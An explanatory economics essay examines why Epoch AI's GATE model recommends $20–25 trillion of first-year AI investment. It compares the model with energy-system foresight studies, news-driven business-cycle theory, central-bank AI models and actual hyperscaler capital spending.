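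Ben Golub, an economist at Northwestern University, wrote in a review of the GATE paper for Epoch AI that the planner's solution is also the market's as long as markets are "sufficiently complete", except in the case of research, whose benefits spill over to others. Markets are complete when people can buy and sell claims to income at any future date and in any circumstances.

The $10 trillion program shows why this condition is demanding. The company behind it has to raise money from people who will receive nothing for eight years. If they all foresee the income and can trade shares in it freely, they will pay up to $33 trillion for the whole program, and raising $10 trillion is easy. If the company can't sell those shares, it has to pay for the program out of its own revenue, like the fifth investor.

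The company's decision also depends on how much of the income it keeps. If customers and competitors end up with 80 percent of the $5 trillion a year, the company's share is worth $6.6 trillion, and it turns down a program that the planner would accept. It needs to keep at least 30 percent. This matches the second investor's break-even odds because a guaranteed 30 percent of the income has the same expected value as a 30 percent chance of all of it.

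The income from AI is harder to collect than the income from most products. If many sellers offered the same trained system, competition would push its price down to the cost of running it, and nobody would recover the cost of training. The planner doesn't have this problem because it doesn't have to sell anything. As Golub observes about research, the market could in principle match the planner if intellectual property rights were good enough to reward the people who pay for discoveries. But such rights usually work by giving the owner some monopoly power, so the market would no longer be fully competitive.

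A market can also invest more than the planner would. Golub points out that when one winner may take most of the profits, companies can overinvest to be that winner. The lack of a real planner therefore doesn't by itself explain why actual spending is so far below GATE's figure.

### Energy models with and without foresight

Researchers who model energy systems have tested what happens when a planner lacks perfect foresight. Their models find the mix of power plants, heating systems and vehicles that meets a country's demand at the lowest cost, usually within a limit on carbon emissions. Most assume perfect foresight, as did 71 percent of the 308 studies that Ruiz Manuel and colleagues reviewed. Another 11 percent used a planner who sees only one investment period at a time, and 2 percent used one who sees a few periods. Nearly all the rest didn't make their assumption clear.

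Modelers usually limit foresight with a rolling horizon. The planner makes the best plan for the next ten years, say, and carries out the first five. It then makes a new ten-year plan, but it can't undo what it has already built. Fuso Nerini, Keppo and Strachan's *Myopic decision making in energy system decarbonisation pathways* did this with a model that the British government uses. The planner had to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 80 percent below their 1990 level by 2050. With perfect foresight, it began building the infrastructure for electric and hydrogen vehicles in the first years of the plan. The short-sighted planners met their early targets with hybrid and natural gas vehicles instead, and later couldn't switch to the cleaner ones fast enough. They made up for it by cutting emissions from electricity and heating much further, at greater cost.

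The extra cost depended on how quickly new technologies could spread. The table gives the total up to 2050, compared with a case that has perfect foresight and the default speed.

| Speed at which new technologies can spread | 20-year horizon | 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the default | About zero | £250 billion |
| Default | Over £100 billion | Over £500 billion |
| Half the default | About £400 billion | Target out of reach |

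Slow technology makes the transition more expensive even for a planner with perfect foresight, so short-sightedness accounts for only part of the extra cost in the bottom row. But the two problems make each other worse, because a planner who can catch up quickly loses little by starting late.

In *Understanding the vicious cycle of myopic foresight and constrained technology deployment*, Mannhardt, Gabrielli and Sansavini (2024) found that the same combination raised emissions in a model of Europe. Their planner had to keep emissions from electricity and heating between 2022 and 2050 below 9.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. A planner who looked only four years ahead and could expand each technology only gradually exceeded this limit by 26 percent. The other three planners stayed within it, including one with perfect foresight and slow expansion and one with a four-year horizon and unrestricted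 expansion. Looking ten years ahead was also enough to meet the limit for a wide range of expansion speeds.

The planner with limited foresight and restricted expansion had total costs 23 percent higher than those of a planner with perfect foresight and unrestricted expansion, so this figure combines the effects of both constraints. The unconstrained planner behaved much like the one in GATE. In the first year of its plan, it added more than 500 gigawatts of generating capacity, mostly wind and solar, because it planned for what the emissions limit would require decades later.

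Mannhardt and colleagues also started their model in 2016 and compared its first six years with what happened. Europe's electricity and heating sectors emitted 9.5 billion tonnes over that period, compared with 10.5 billion under the model's short-sighted, slow-moving planner and 6.8 billion under its unrestricted planner with perfect foresight. They conclude that Europe behaved like a short-sighted planner. Actual emissions were closer to that planner's, but the two planners differ in both foresight and speed of expansion, so part of the difference between their emissions may be due to practical limits on building rather than a failure to look ahead.

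Other studies found smaller effects. *Myopic versus perfect foresight target setting for Indonesia’s net zero electricity transition* (Yuwono, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) compares emissions targets set in advance, without regard to their long-term consequences, with targets optimized over the whole period to 2100, rather than using a rolling horizon. The short-sighted targets postponed investment and made the transition between 2.7 and 32 percent more expensive, although the difference was at most 2.4 percent of the electricity system's total cost. In a regional energy model, Thomsen, Saad Hussein and colleagues (2021) found that limited foresight gave results fairly similar to those of perfect foresight and took much less computing time. *Which model features matter?* (2020) compares models of Europe's power market and concludes that planners with and without foresight may reach the same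 long-run energy mix by different routes. The difference became important when the carbon price rose slowly.

Foresight can also delay investment. A planner that knows solar panels will become cheaper whatever it does may wait for the lower price, which Ruiz Manuel and colleagues call opportunistic behavior. Only 5 percent of the studies they reviewed modeled technologies as getting cheaper as more were installed. GATE's planner has less reason to wait, because its own research spending improves chips and algorithms.

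On balance, short-sighted planners in these models tend to start too late, which does the most harm when the benefits are distant and catching up is slow. Both conditions apply in GATE, where most of the gains arrive near full automation and building up compute quickly is heavily penalized. A GATE planner with a short horizon would probably spend less at the start. The energy studies can't show how much less, because an energy planner has to meet demand every year and the emissions limit eventually forces it to build cleaner technologies, while nothing in GATE forces anyone to automate the economy. Users can't simply shorten the planner's horizon to find out, because Epoch AI's list of settings doesn't include it.

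These comparisons also favor foresight by design, since the future that the planner foresees is always the one that arrives. In Fuso Nerini and colleagues' British model, the planner with a 20-year horizon had slightly lower total costs than the one with perfect foresight until about 2040, and higher total costs after that. They suggest that planning 20 years ahead and adjusting along the way could turn out better than committing early to a single forecast if future policies, technologies or demand are very uncertain. With a 10-year horizon, or with technologies that spread slowly, not looking further ahead raised costs much more, and in one case the planner couldn't reach the target.

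## Why the model spends trillions at the start

GATE's planner looks 160 years ahead and knows the outcome of every plan, so it is willing to invest for a distant payoff. Its first-year spending depends on how much full automation is worth and how much sooner extra spending could achieve it.

### The published figures

Epoch AI gave two figures when it announced the model in March 2025, and Potlogea and Ho gave another that June.

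| Date | What the money pays for | Share of GWP | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Computing hardware | More than 10% | More than $11 trillion |
| March 2025 | All AI development, default settings | 20% | Nearly $20 trillion |
| June 2025 | All AI investment in 2025, default settings | 24% | $25 trillion |

The March figures are consistent, because the lower one excludes research and is only a minimum. Epoch AI described it as a roughly 50-fold increase, which fits the model's starting hardware spending of $200 billion a year. The dollar amounts are loosely rounded, since 20 percent of GATE's starting output is $22 trillion, and $25 trillion is closer to 23 percent than 24.

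Potlogea and Ho don't say why the default figure rose between March and June. Epoch AI may have changed some settings, since its paper and its website disagree about the returns to research. The computation may also have produced a somewhat different plan. Either way, the increase is small compared with the gap between the model's spending and actual spending. Including research, AI spending in GATE starts at about $305 billion a year, and the planner raises it 66-fold or 82-fold, depending on which default figure is right. US spending on data centers, computing hardware and networking was only 1.4 percent of output in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

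The planner can jump to this level of spending in a single year because its budget doesn't depend on the previous year's. In GATE, expanding the stock of hardware quickly costs extra, but raising the budget quickly does not. Some other macroeconomic models include a cost for sudden changes in investment, and if GATE did too, spending would probably start lower and rise more gradually.

### The prize

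Potlogea and Ho attribute the early spending mainly to how much investors stand to gain. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every job would capture much of that. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 report on the limits to larger training runs, puts the figure at $60 trillion. GATE's production function implies about $72 trillion, because it assigns 65 percent of output to labor.

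The planner doesn't sell anything, so it gains when AI adds to the work people already do. If AI took over every job and did the same amount of work, output would stay the same and the planner would gain nothing. Labor income is therefore a natural measure of the potential gain for a company selling AI workers, but not for the planner. If AI supplied as much labor on every task as people do now, on top of their work, labor would double and GATE's output would rise by 57 percent, or about $63 trillion a year, even with no new machines. So $50 trillion a year is a fair, slightly low estimate of what one extra workforce is worth to the planner. After full automation, the planner can keep adding workforces, which makes the eventual gain much larger.

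### What an earlier arrival is worth

The planner expects to reach full automation eventually, so the early spending mostly makes it happen sooner. To illustrate how much that is worth, Potlogea and Ho cite a calculation in an appendix to the 2024 report. It uses a hypothetical household whose consumption stays constant until AI automates the economy and then becomes unlimited, and estimates how much consumption the household would give up every year to have this happen in 20 years instead of 30.

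1. Before automation, the household falls short of the highest satisfaction it could have. The yearly shortfall is proportional to *c*<sup>−(η − 1)</sup>, where *c* is consumption and η is the curvature setting. After automation the shortfall is zero.
2. Each year counts for 2 percent less than the one before. Adding up the shortfalls for years 0 to 20 gives a total proportional to 1 − 0.98<sup>21</sup>, or 0.346. For years 0 to 30 it is 1 − 0.98<sup>31</sup>, or 0.465.
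3. The household is indifferent when the lower consumption over the shorter wait produces the same total shortfall. With η at 2, this happens when it consumes 0.346 / 0.465, or 74 percent, of what it otherwise would.

The household would therefore give up 26 percent of its consumption every year to gain ten years. Epoch AI estimates this at about $4.7 trillion a year for the United States and describes the assumptions as aggressive.

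The household in GATE would give up even more. It is less patient, with a net discount rate of 4.75 percent, but its η is only 1.45, so it still values extra consumption a good deal when it is already rich. Putting these values into the same formula raises the sacrifice from 26 to 36 percent.

Unlimited consumption is an extreme assumption, and few people would expect $20 trillion to bring automation forward by ten years. The next table shows what the household would give up, under GATE's preferences, to have automation in nine years instead of ten, including when the reward is smaller. World consumption is about $80 trillion a year if people save the 27 percent of output that Epoch AI assumes.

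| Automation multiplies consumption by | Share of consumption given up each year until then | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | $3.5 trillion |
| 10 | 10% | $8 trillion |
| No limit | 15% | $12 trillion |

If the reward is tenfold, the household would be willing to give up $20 trillion a year to bring automation forward by about 2.4 years. If the reward is unlimited, 1.7 years would be enough. A budget of this size therefore isn't absurd for someone who is certain that automation is coming and that money will speed it up. Whether the money would actually bring automation forward that much depends on how fast spending can produce better AI.

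### A boom raises the required return

The calculation above assumes that consumption stays constant until automation arrives. In GATE's default run, the economy booms well before then, which raises the return investors require.

As a simplified example, suppose spending today gives the world one extra year of the $50 trillion prize, ten years from now. At a required return of *r*, that extra year is worth $50 trillion × e<sup>−10*r*</sup> today.

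- If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the household requires 7.9 percent. At 8 percent, the extra year is worth $22 trillion.
- If consumption grows by 20 percent a year, the household requires 34 percent, and the extra year is worth only $1.7 trillion.

These numbers imply that a planner that foresees a boom should spend far less than one that foresees ordinary growth, but they hold the prize at $50 trillion a year. If the prize grew with the economy at 20 percent a year, it would be about $370 trillion a year by the time it arrived, and the extra year would be worth $12 trillion today.

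When the prize grows with the economy, growth of *g* raises the prize by *g* a year and the required return by η*g*. These two effects mostly cancel out because η is only a little above 1. The extra year then loses value at a rate of β + (η − 1)*g* for every year the planner has to wait, which is 5.9 percent in the slow economy and 14 percent in the fast one. Fast growth therefore cuts the value of the extra year by a little more than half, from $28 trillion to $12 trillion.

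Even $12 trillion is less than the planner spends on AI in the first year. A budget of $20–25 trillion makes sense if it brings full automation forward by about two years, or if full automation adds more than the equivalent of one extra workforce, as it does in GATE.

### Why quick expansion is so expensive

GATE makes it very hard to buy time with hardware. If the planner wants to install hardware that would normally cost *I* dollars, it has to spend:

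total spending = *Q* / (χ*aH*) × ((1 + *aIH* / *Q*)<sup>χ</sup> − 1)

*Q* is the existing stock of compute and *H* is hardware efficiency, so *IH* / *Q* measures the size of the purchase relative to the stock. χ, 4 by default, determines how steeply the cost rises. The timescale *a*, 2 years by default, determines how fast the stock can grow before the penalty becomes serious. For very small purchases, the formula reduces to *I*, so there is no penalty.

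GATE begins with 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP a year of compute. If that is the whole initial stock, it would cost $10 billion to buy at the model's starting price, and the formula becomes:

total spending = $1.25 billion × ((1 + *I* / $5 billion)<sup>4</sup> − 1)

| Spending in the first year | Normal price of the hardware | New compute (FLOP a year) | Cost of one more dollar's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
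| $200 billion | $13 billion | 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | $45 |
| $2 trillion | $27 billion | 2.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> | $250 |
| $20 trillion | $51 billion | 5.1 × 10<sup>28</sup> | $1,420 |

Spending a hundred times as much buys only four times as much hardware, and more than 99 percent of the $20 trillion goes to the penalty. At χ = 3, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the same spending would buy 5.5 times as much hardware, and at χ = 5, the top of the range, it would buy 3.3 times as much.

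A planner would pay $1,420 for a dollar's worth of chips because a digital worker eventually needs so few of them. For a task 30 percent of the way up the list, it needs only 50 cents' worth. Those chips cost about $700 at the penalty price, while the average human worker produces about $30,000 of output a year.

The starting values are hard to reconcile. According to the formula, the $200 billion that companies were already spending bought hardware worth $13 billion. That would mean they were paying about 16 times the normal price, far more than anyone paid for an H100. One reason is that Epoch AI based the initial compute on an estimate of about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP a year and divided it by ten, because most existing hardware wasn't available for AI. With the undivided figure, the penalty is milder, and $20 trillion buys about five times as much as $200 billion instead of four.

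In another respect the penalty may be too weak, because it raises the cost of hardware but still lets everything the planner pays for arrive within the year. The 2-year timescale comes from a survey of 635 chip factories, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. No amount of money would have made a factory begun in 2025 supply chips that year. In its 2024 report, Epoch AI projected that production of AI chips would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, whereas GATE's planner can quadruple its purchases immediately if it is willing to pay.

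### Why the planner starts early anyway

High costs discourage a large purchase in any one year, but they also discourage delay. These costs depend on how much the planner adds relative to its existing stock, so a given stock is far cheaper to reach over more years. The table shows the total cost of growing the initial stock 100-fold at a constant annual rate, assuming the chips neither wear out nor improve.

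| Years taken | Total cost | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,800 trillion | $163 trillion |
| 4 | $46 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 8 | $6.6 trillion | $52 billion |
| 12 | $3.4 trillion | $16 billion |

A planner that wants the larger stock in eight years can start now, build gradually and pay $6.6 trillion, or wait four years and pay $46 trillion. If chips improved by 27.5 percent a year, the $46 trillion bill would fall by more than half, but the gradual plan would benefit too.

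These costs alone don't explain spending trillions at the start, since the eight-year plan begins with only $52 billion. They give the planner a reason to begin at once. The value of arriving sooner then determines how fast it goes, and a planner that spends trillions at the start is paying a very high price for speed. If all of a $20 trillion budget went to hardware, the stock would grow almost sixfold in the first year, after allowing for wear. At that pace it would be 100 times larger in less than three years.

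The planner has a similar reason to start research early. Because λ is only 0.14, a large research budget is much less effective per dollar than a small one. Spending $1 trillion on software research in one year would raise the rate of progress from 70 percent to about 147 percent for that year. Spending $100 billion a year for ten years would raise it to about 106 percent at first and keep it above normal throughout, although progress would slow as the easy ideas ran out. The planner therefore can't make up for a delay by spending the saved money later.

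Research also lasts. Suppose the planner has another $495 billion to spend in the first year:

- Put into software research, it raises the budget to $500 billion and the rate of progress to about 133 percent. A year later, the planner has about 37 percent more effective compute than it would have had.
- Put into hardware, on top of the existing $200 billion, it gives the planner about 33 percent more compute a year later.

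Buying chips and funding software research yield roughly equal gains at first, but 30 percent of the chips wear out every year, while software improvements last. Part of software's advantage fades because further improvements become harder to find. The planner still has good reason to spend heavily on research before there is much for AI to do. Hardware research takes longer to produce gains.

Training also accumulates, but early training adds little to the total. If the planner used all of its initial compute for training for a year, it would add 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, a millionth of what full automation requires, and later training would soon add far more. Early training is useful mainly because it lets AI do some new tasks sooner, and the extra output can then pay for more AI.

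For the first of those tasks, a huge budget saves little time. The planner could train past the threshold for new automation in about seven months with the stock that $200 billion leaves after one year, and in a little over two months with the stock that $20 trillion leaves. The difference grows for harder tasks. If neither hardware nor software improved any further, the training needed to make 30 percent of tasks possible to automate would take about 12 years with the smaller stock and about four with the larger one.

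The 2024 report concluded that if past trends continued, a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, using a cluster of chips that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In GATE, a run of that size would let AI do nearly 30 percent of tasks, even without better algorithms. GATE's planner spends trillions to automate tasks sooner than those trends would allow.

### Taking the money from ordinary capital

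The planner takes much of its $20–25 trillion from ordinary capital, which earns a low return at the start. The last dollar of ordinary capital produces 8.6 cents of output a year and loses 6.5 cents to wear, for a return of about 2 percent. The household requires 5 percent even if its consumption isn't growing. So GATE's planner would want to run down some of the world's $450 trillion of ordinary capital even if AI didn't exist.

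Replacing worn-out capital costs about $30 trillion a year, including adjustment costs. The planner can't turn an existing factory into a data center, but it can stop replacing old ones, which would free more than enough for the whole AI budget. After one year without any replacement, ordinary capital would be 6.5 percent smaller, but output would be only 2.3 percent lower, or about $2.6 trillion a year. The loss would grow if the planner kept this up for long.

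Ordinary capital is also easier to rebuild than computing hardware. Its penalty rises with the square of the investment instead of the fourth power, and its timescale is one year instead of two.

| Increase in the stock within one year | Extra cost for ordinary capital | Extra cost for computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 34% |
| 100% | 50% | 900% |

A planner that neglects ordinary capital for a few years can therefore catch up later at little extra expense, and by then each machine will have more labor to work with. Falling behind on compute is much harder to put right. (Epoch AI's documentation makes the penalty on ordinary capital sound harsher than it is. It says that about 70 percent of the money is lost if a year's investment equals the existing stock. The formula gives a loss of 27 percent, so about 70 percent is actually what remains.)

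The boom also shifts investment toward computing hardware, because it raises the required return, which hurts long-lived assets the most. An asset has to earn enough to cover both the required return and its own wear. When growth rises from 2 to 20 percent, the amount a dollar of ordinary capital must earn each year rises from about 14 cents to 40, nearly three times as much. For computing hardware it rises from 38 cents to 64, only 1.7 times as much, because chips wear out much faster than ordinary capital and most of what they had to earn was already needed to cover wear.

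The planner could also pay for AI by cutting consumption, but because a boom is coming, that would hurt the household more than leaving old factories unreplaced.

Some of the headline figure may come from how Epoch AI chose the starting values. It calculated the capital stock from the world's actual savings rate but took the household's preferences from other research. Combined, these values give the household more ordinary capital than it wants. Without growth or AI, it would prefer about 37 percent less. The planner therefore wants to move money out of ordinary capital from the start, and AI is the most attractive place to put it. A lower discount rate, which the evidence probably supports, would make ordinary capital more attractive, although a more patient planner would also value AI's distant returns more highly.

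### The settings that matter most

In Epoch AI's experience, four settings matter most to the model's results in general. Two of them, the compute required for full automation and the FLOP gap fraction, determine how much effective compute it takes to automate each task. The other two, the returns to hardware research and to software research, affect how expensive that compute is. The list is not specific to the first-year budget, and Epoch AI said it planned to publish a proper sensitivity analysis.

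The value of spending early depends on how large a training run full automation requires, because that determines how far away the prize is. The next table gives this requirement at the bottom, default and top of Epoch AI's range. It also shows how many years it would take to reach each one if training compute kept growing fivefold a year and algorithms kept improving by 70 percent a year. The last column is today's value of gaining one extra year of the prize, if both the prize and the economy grow by 20 percent a year until then.

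| Effective compute for full automation | Training run, relative to the start | Years on recent trends | Value of one extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP | 63,000 | 5 | $24 trillion |
| 10<sup>36.5</sup> FLOP | 200 million | 9 | $14 trillion |
| 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP | 6 trillion | 14 | $7 trillion |

The value changes by a factor of about three when the requirement changes by a factor of 100 million. This may help explain why GATE produces large investments under many settings. In its announcement, Epoch AI reported that even with modest returns to research, effective compute in the model consistently grew enough to automate most tasks within two decades. A household that discounts the future slowly still places a high value on a payoff 20 years away, provided it knows the payoff will come.

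The calculation with a fast-growing economy depends heavily on η, which Epoch AI's list doesn't include. At the default of 1.45, an extra year of the growing prize, ten years away, is worth $12 trillion. At 3, which is well inside Epoch AI's range of 1 to 6, it is worth about $600 billion. GATE's planner would respond to a higher η by investing less, which would slow the boom and bring the required return back down, so the effect on its budget would be smaller than these figures suggest. The discount rate matters less. Raising it from 3 to 7 percent, the ends of Epoch AI's range, lowers the value of the extra year from $15 trillion to $10 trillion.

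GATE keeps the way people and AI work together fixed, with no setting to vary it, but Golub expects it to change substantially over the period the model covers. He considered this one of the changes most likely to alter the model's predictions about automation. It could shift the budget in either direction. If people become better at working alongside AI, partial automation pays off sooner, but the last step to full automation adds less.

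## Expecting a boom and causing one

GATE's planner foresees a boom that will happen only if the planner pays for it. An investor with perfect foresight might instead know that productivity will rise whatever anyone does, as a farmer might know that next year's weather will be good. Such an investor may have good reason to spend less now. Most economic research on anticipated technology deals with gains that arrive on their own, as do several models economists have applied to AI.

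### A two-period example

Suppose a household earns $100 now and $60 later, and each dollar it invests now returns one dollar later. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that it isn't impatient and that its satisfaction is the logarithm of its consumption (η = 1). It does best by consuming the same amount in both periods, so without AI it invests $20. The table shows how its plan changes if it knows that AI is coming.

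| What AI does | Invested now | Consumed now | Consumed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20 | $80 | $80 |
| Adds $40 later, whatever the household does | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Adds $40 later if the household pays $30 now | $30 | $70 | $100 |
| Doubles the payoff on every dollar invested now | $35 | $65 | $130 |

If the extra $40 is free, the household will have $100 later without saving anything, so it stops investing. If the same $40 costs $30, the household buys it. Sums of logarithms rank options in the same order as products of the original numbers, so the household can compare 70 × 100 = 7,000 if it buys with 80 × 80 = 6,400 if it doesn't. It would pay up to $36, or about $35 with GATE's η of 1.45.

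Total investment can fall even if the household has to pay for the boom. Whether or not it has to pay, the household drops its ordinary $20 investment because AI will provide for its future. If AI cost only $10, the household would still buy it, but its total investment would fall from $20 to $10. Total investment rises only if AI costs more than $20.

In the last row, AI arrives regardless, but the household benefits only in proportion to what it has invested. The higher return on each dollar encourages saving, but expecting to be richer discourages it. At η = 1, the higher return matters more. At η = 6, the top of Epoch AI's range, the household cares much more about keeping its consumption even, and it would invest about $17, less than it would without AI.

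This household has only one chance to invest. If it had several years' warning, it could consume freely at first and invest shortly before the return rose. Waiting is much less attractive if today's spending determines when AI arrives.

### News about future productivity

About a century ago, economists such as Arthur Pigou suggested that good news about the future could cause a boom now. The late 1990s looked like an example. Stock analysts' forecasts of long-run earnings growth for large American companies rose from about 11.5 percent a year in 1995 to 17.7 percent in 2001, while actual earnings grew by about 11 percent a year between 1995 and 2000. Investment rose with the forecasts, then fell when the new technologies did less than expected.

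*Can News About the Future Drive the Business Cycle?* (Jaimovich and Rebelo, 2006) explains why standard growth models have trouble producing this pattern. In these models, people who learn that productivity will rise feel richer, so they consume more and work less. Output falls, and investment falls too because people consume a larger share of that output, so the good news causes a recession before productivity rises.

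Paul Beaudry and Franck Portier built the first model in which good news causes an expansion. In the model, people want to use durable and non-durable consumer goods together, so if they know that non-durable goods will become easier to produce, they start making more durable goods in advance. Beaudry and Portier later found that US recessions nearly always followed periods when the economy had accumulated too much capital, according to the summary in CFA Institute's *News Driven Business Cycles* (2015). This is what we would expect if companies sometimes invest in response to news that turns out to be wrong.

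Jaimovich and Rebelo kept the standard model but added three assumptions:

- Changing the level of investment quickly is expensive. Companies will want to invest a lot once productivity rises, so they start increasing investment when they hear the news.
- Companies can run their machines harder, at the price of wearing them out sooner. This is worth doing because investing early makes later investment cheaper, so worn-out machines cost less to replace. The extra output allows consumption and investment to rise together.
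- Feeling richer has little immediate effect on how much people work. As evidence, Jaimovich and Rebelo cite a study of lottery winners, in which prizes of $15,000 a year for 20 years didn't change how much people worked.

Households in the model learn that productivity will rise permanently by 1 percent in six months. Consumption, investment, output and hours worked all increase immediately. These results hold for a wide range of settings, but not if feeling richer reduces work as much as it does in many standard models. If companies can't run their machines harder and feeling richer has no effect on work, output stays the same at first. Consumption still rises, so investment must fall.

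GATE resembles this last case. It leaves out the choice between work and leisure, an omission Epoch AI lists among the model's simplifications, and it has no way to run machines harder. Output in the first year is therefore fixed, so the planner can consume more that year only by investing less. GATE's penalty for expanding quickly still gives the planner some reason to build early.

### What GATE's planner would lose by waiting

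The planner in GATE has to buy AI. If it stopped all AI spending, research would stop and the existing chips would gradually wear out. Even if the planner used every remaining chip for training, the share of tasks AI can do would rise only from 10 percent to about 17 percent.

Suppose that AI would become able to do every task in eight years, however much anyone spent. The planner would no longer need to train AI, but it would still want enough chips by then to run digital workers, and research to get more work out of each chip. A thousandfold increase in compute, together with the software progress that current budgets would buy, could run a digital workforce about as large as the human one. If the planner expanded at a steady pace, hardware in the first year would cost about $440 billion according to GATE's formulas, including replacements for worn-out chips. For a 10,000-fold increase,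 it would cost about $1.5 trillion.

Both figures are far below GATE's recommended $20–25 trillion. Most of its initial AI spending therefore seems to come from the planner's power to bring automation forward. The comparison is rough because it assumes that little changes before the eighth year and that chips never improve. The planner might also build more ordinary machines for the digital workers to use.

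The world has to invest to cause a boom, but a single company can expect to benefit without investing. A bank that plans to use AI in 2030 can buy whatever developers have produced by then, even if it contributes nothing to their work now. If every company waited, the boom would come later. But under the textbook conditions in which a market produces the same outcome as the planner, developers would earn enough from future customers to make spending now worthwhile.

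### Central-bank models of an AI boom

*The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, a 2024 paper by Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, compares an AI boom that people foresee with one that they don't. Its model covers the main industries of the US economy, which buy from one another and sell to households. In the model, AI raises productivity growth for ten years, more in industries such as finance, where many jobs involve abilities that AI might help with, than in farming and transport.

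BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2024* compares two scenarios for productivity gains from AI. In the first, households and companies don't anticipate the later gains, and output, consumption and investment all rise as productivity improves. In the second, they know the whole path in advance, so households consume more at the expense of investment, and output grows more slowly at first. Investment picks up later, and the economy reaches the same end point as in the first scenario.

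The productivity gains are the same in both versions, so foresight alone accounts for the lower early investment. The model has no AI developers whose spending determines how quickly the technology improves, so an investor who waits doesn't delay that improvement.

Inflation also differs between the two versions. AI lowers inflation at first if people don't see the gains coming, because companies can produce more before households start to spend more. If people do see them coming, spending rises first and pushes prices up. The BIS considers the first version more likely, because earlier technologies with similarly broad uses initially lowered inflation.

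*Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in March 2026, also treats AI as news about future productivity. Before productivity rises, households spend more because they expect higher incomes later, and companies modestly increase investment to prepare for the better technology. Inflation also rises, and the central bank responds by raising interest rates. So even among models where AI arrives on its own, foresight can either raise investment slightly or lower it.

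### Automation on a fixed timetable

The models in the previous section treat AI as a general rise in productivity. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models it as machines taking over tasks, as GATE does. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can.) In the paper's model, the maximum complexity of the tasks machines can do grows at a fixed exponential rate, based on trends such as the steady improvement of computer chips. The household can't change this timetable, but it knows it in advance and chooses how much to save.

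Capital performs the automated tasks and people do the rest. Each newly automated task gives capital another use, which raises the return on it and encourages the household to save. Wages depend on a race between automation and this saving. Automation crowds people into fewer tasks, while extra capital makes their work scarce and valuable again. If *f* is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, people earn more than an equal amount of capital only while:

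capital / labor > *f* / (1 − *f*)

The model starts with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labor. If that ratio never changed, people would lose their advantage once machines could do 82 percent of tasks. With 8 units of capital for each unit of labor, people would keep their advantage until machines could do 89 percent.

Korinek and Suh simulate full automation in 20 years, full automation in five, and a scenario in which machines quickly take over many tasks but never all of them. In the third scenario, wages collapse and then begin to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has accumulated. With full automation, wages stay low and the economy eventually grows by 18 percent a year. Korinek and Suh's formula for long-run saving implies that the household then invests 56 percent of output.

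The household begins saving well before full automation. Keeping capital at its starting level takes about 22 percent of output. Solving the model for the household's best plan gives an initial investment rate of about 25 percent if full automation is 20 years away, and 33 percent if it is five years away. Once automation is complete, capital earns 40 percent a year after depreciation. The household will want far more capital by then than it could build from a single year's output, so it starts early even though nothing it does can speed up automation.

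An increase in investment from 22 to 33 percent of output would be worth about $12 trillion a year in an economy the size of the world's. So a household that is certain of full automation within five years may invest trillions more even if it can't influence the date. But the model doesn't separate chips from ordinary machines, so this money goes into capital of every kind. The model also has no penalty for expanding capital quickly, which makes it easier for the household to act on what it foresees.

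The result depends heavily on η, which Korinek and Suh set at 2. At η = 6, with full automation five years away, the household would invest only about 10 percent of output at first and let its capital shrink, because it would want to enjoy some of its future wealth now. Korinek and Suh state that capital never falls below its starting level for any household that plans ahead. They account for the higher return on capital but seem to overlook the household's wish to consume more in advance.

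### Who supplies the money and who buys the output

In GATE and in Korinek and Suh's model, all the money for investment must come from a household whose required return rises when it foresees a boom. Wachter and Wachter instead assume that global investors supply as much money as AI companies want at a fixed required return. In their model, AI booms arrive by chance, regardless of how much companies spend. A greater chance of a boom still raises investment immediately, because companies must install capital before they know whether the boom will happen.

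Investment also depends on expected sales. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* describes an economy of workers, who spend most of their income, and owners of capital, who spend a smaller share of theirs. Automation shifts income from the workers to the owners, so total consumption falls unless the government or central bank responds. Companies that expect weak sales then invest less, even though AI has made them more productive. GATE can't produce this outcome because it has only one household.

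By 2026, AI investment was rising well before any clear effect on productivity. A BIS bulletin that year described a global investment boom that was already having large effects on demand, while the size and timing of the productivity gains remained uncertain. In Aldasoro and colleagues' model, people who foresaw the gains would have delayed much of that investment. Actual investors may be spending early because better AI depends on their spending, as in GATE. But they might also spend early if AI were coming anyway and data centers took years to build, so the timing of the boom doesn't show whether they expect AI progress to depend on their investment.

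## What actual AI spending implies about investors' beliefs

GATE calculates how much a planner will spend, given what the planner knows. Economists can also work backward from actual spending. Companies rarely publish what they expect from automation, but they report what they spend on data centers, and economists can use those figures to estimate how large a payoff would justify the spending.

### What the largest companies spend

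Wachter and Wachter collected the capital expenditure of the five largest US spenders from regulatory filings. The total was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, then rose 51 percent in 2024 and another 69 percent in 2025. In June 2026, Wachter and Wachter expected it to nearly double that year. No company had given a figure for 2027, so they estimated it from signed contracts, leases that hadn't yet started and similar commitments. The table compares their figures, in billions of dollars, with the companies' forecasts as of October 2026.

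| Company | 2025 | 2026, as of June | 2026, latest | 2027 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 21 | 65 | about 75 | 105 |
| Total | 381 | 755 | about 800 | 1,090 |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the latest figures for the first four companies. Oracle's financial year runs from June to May. The company expects to spend $90–95 billion in the current one (Holloway, 2026, *Oracle Q1 Results*) and aimed for about $50 billion in the previous one. Together, these figures imply roughly $75 billion for calendar 2026.

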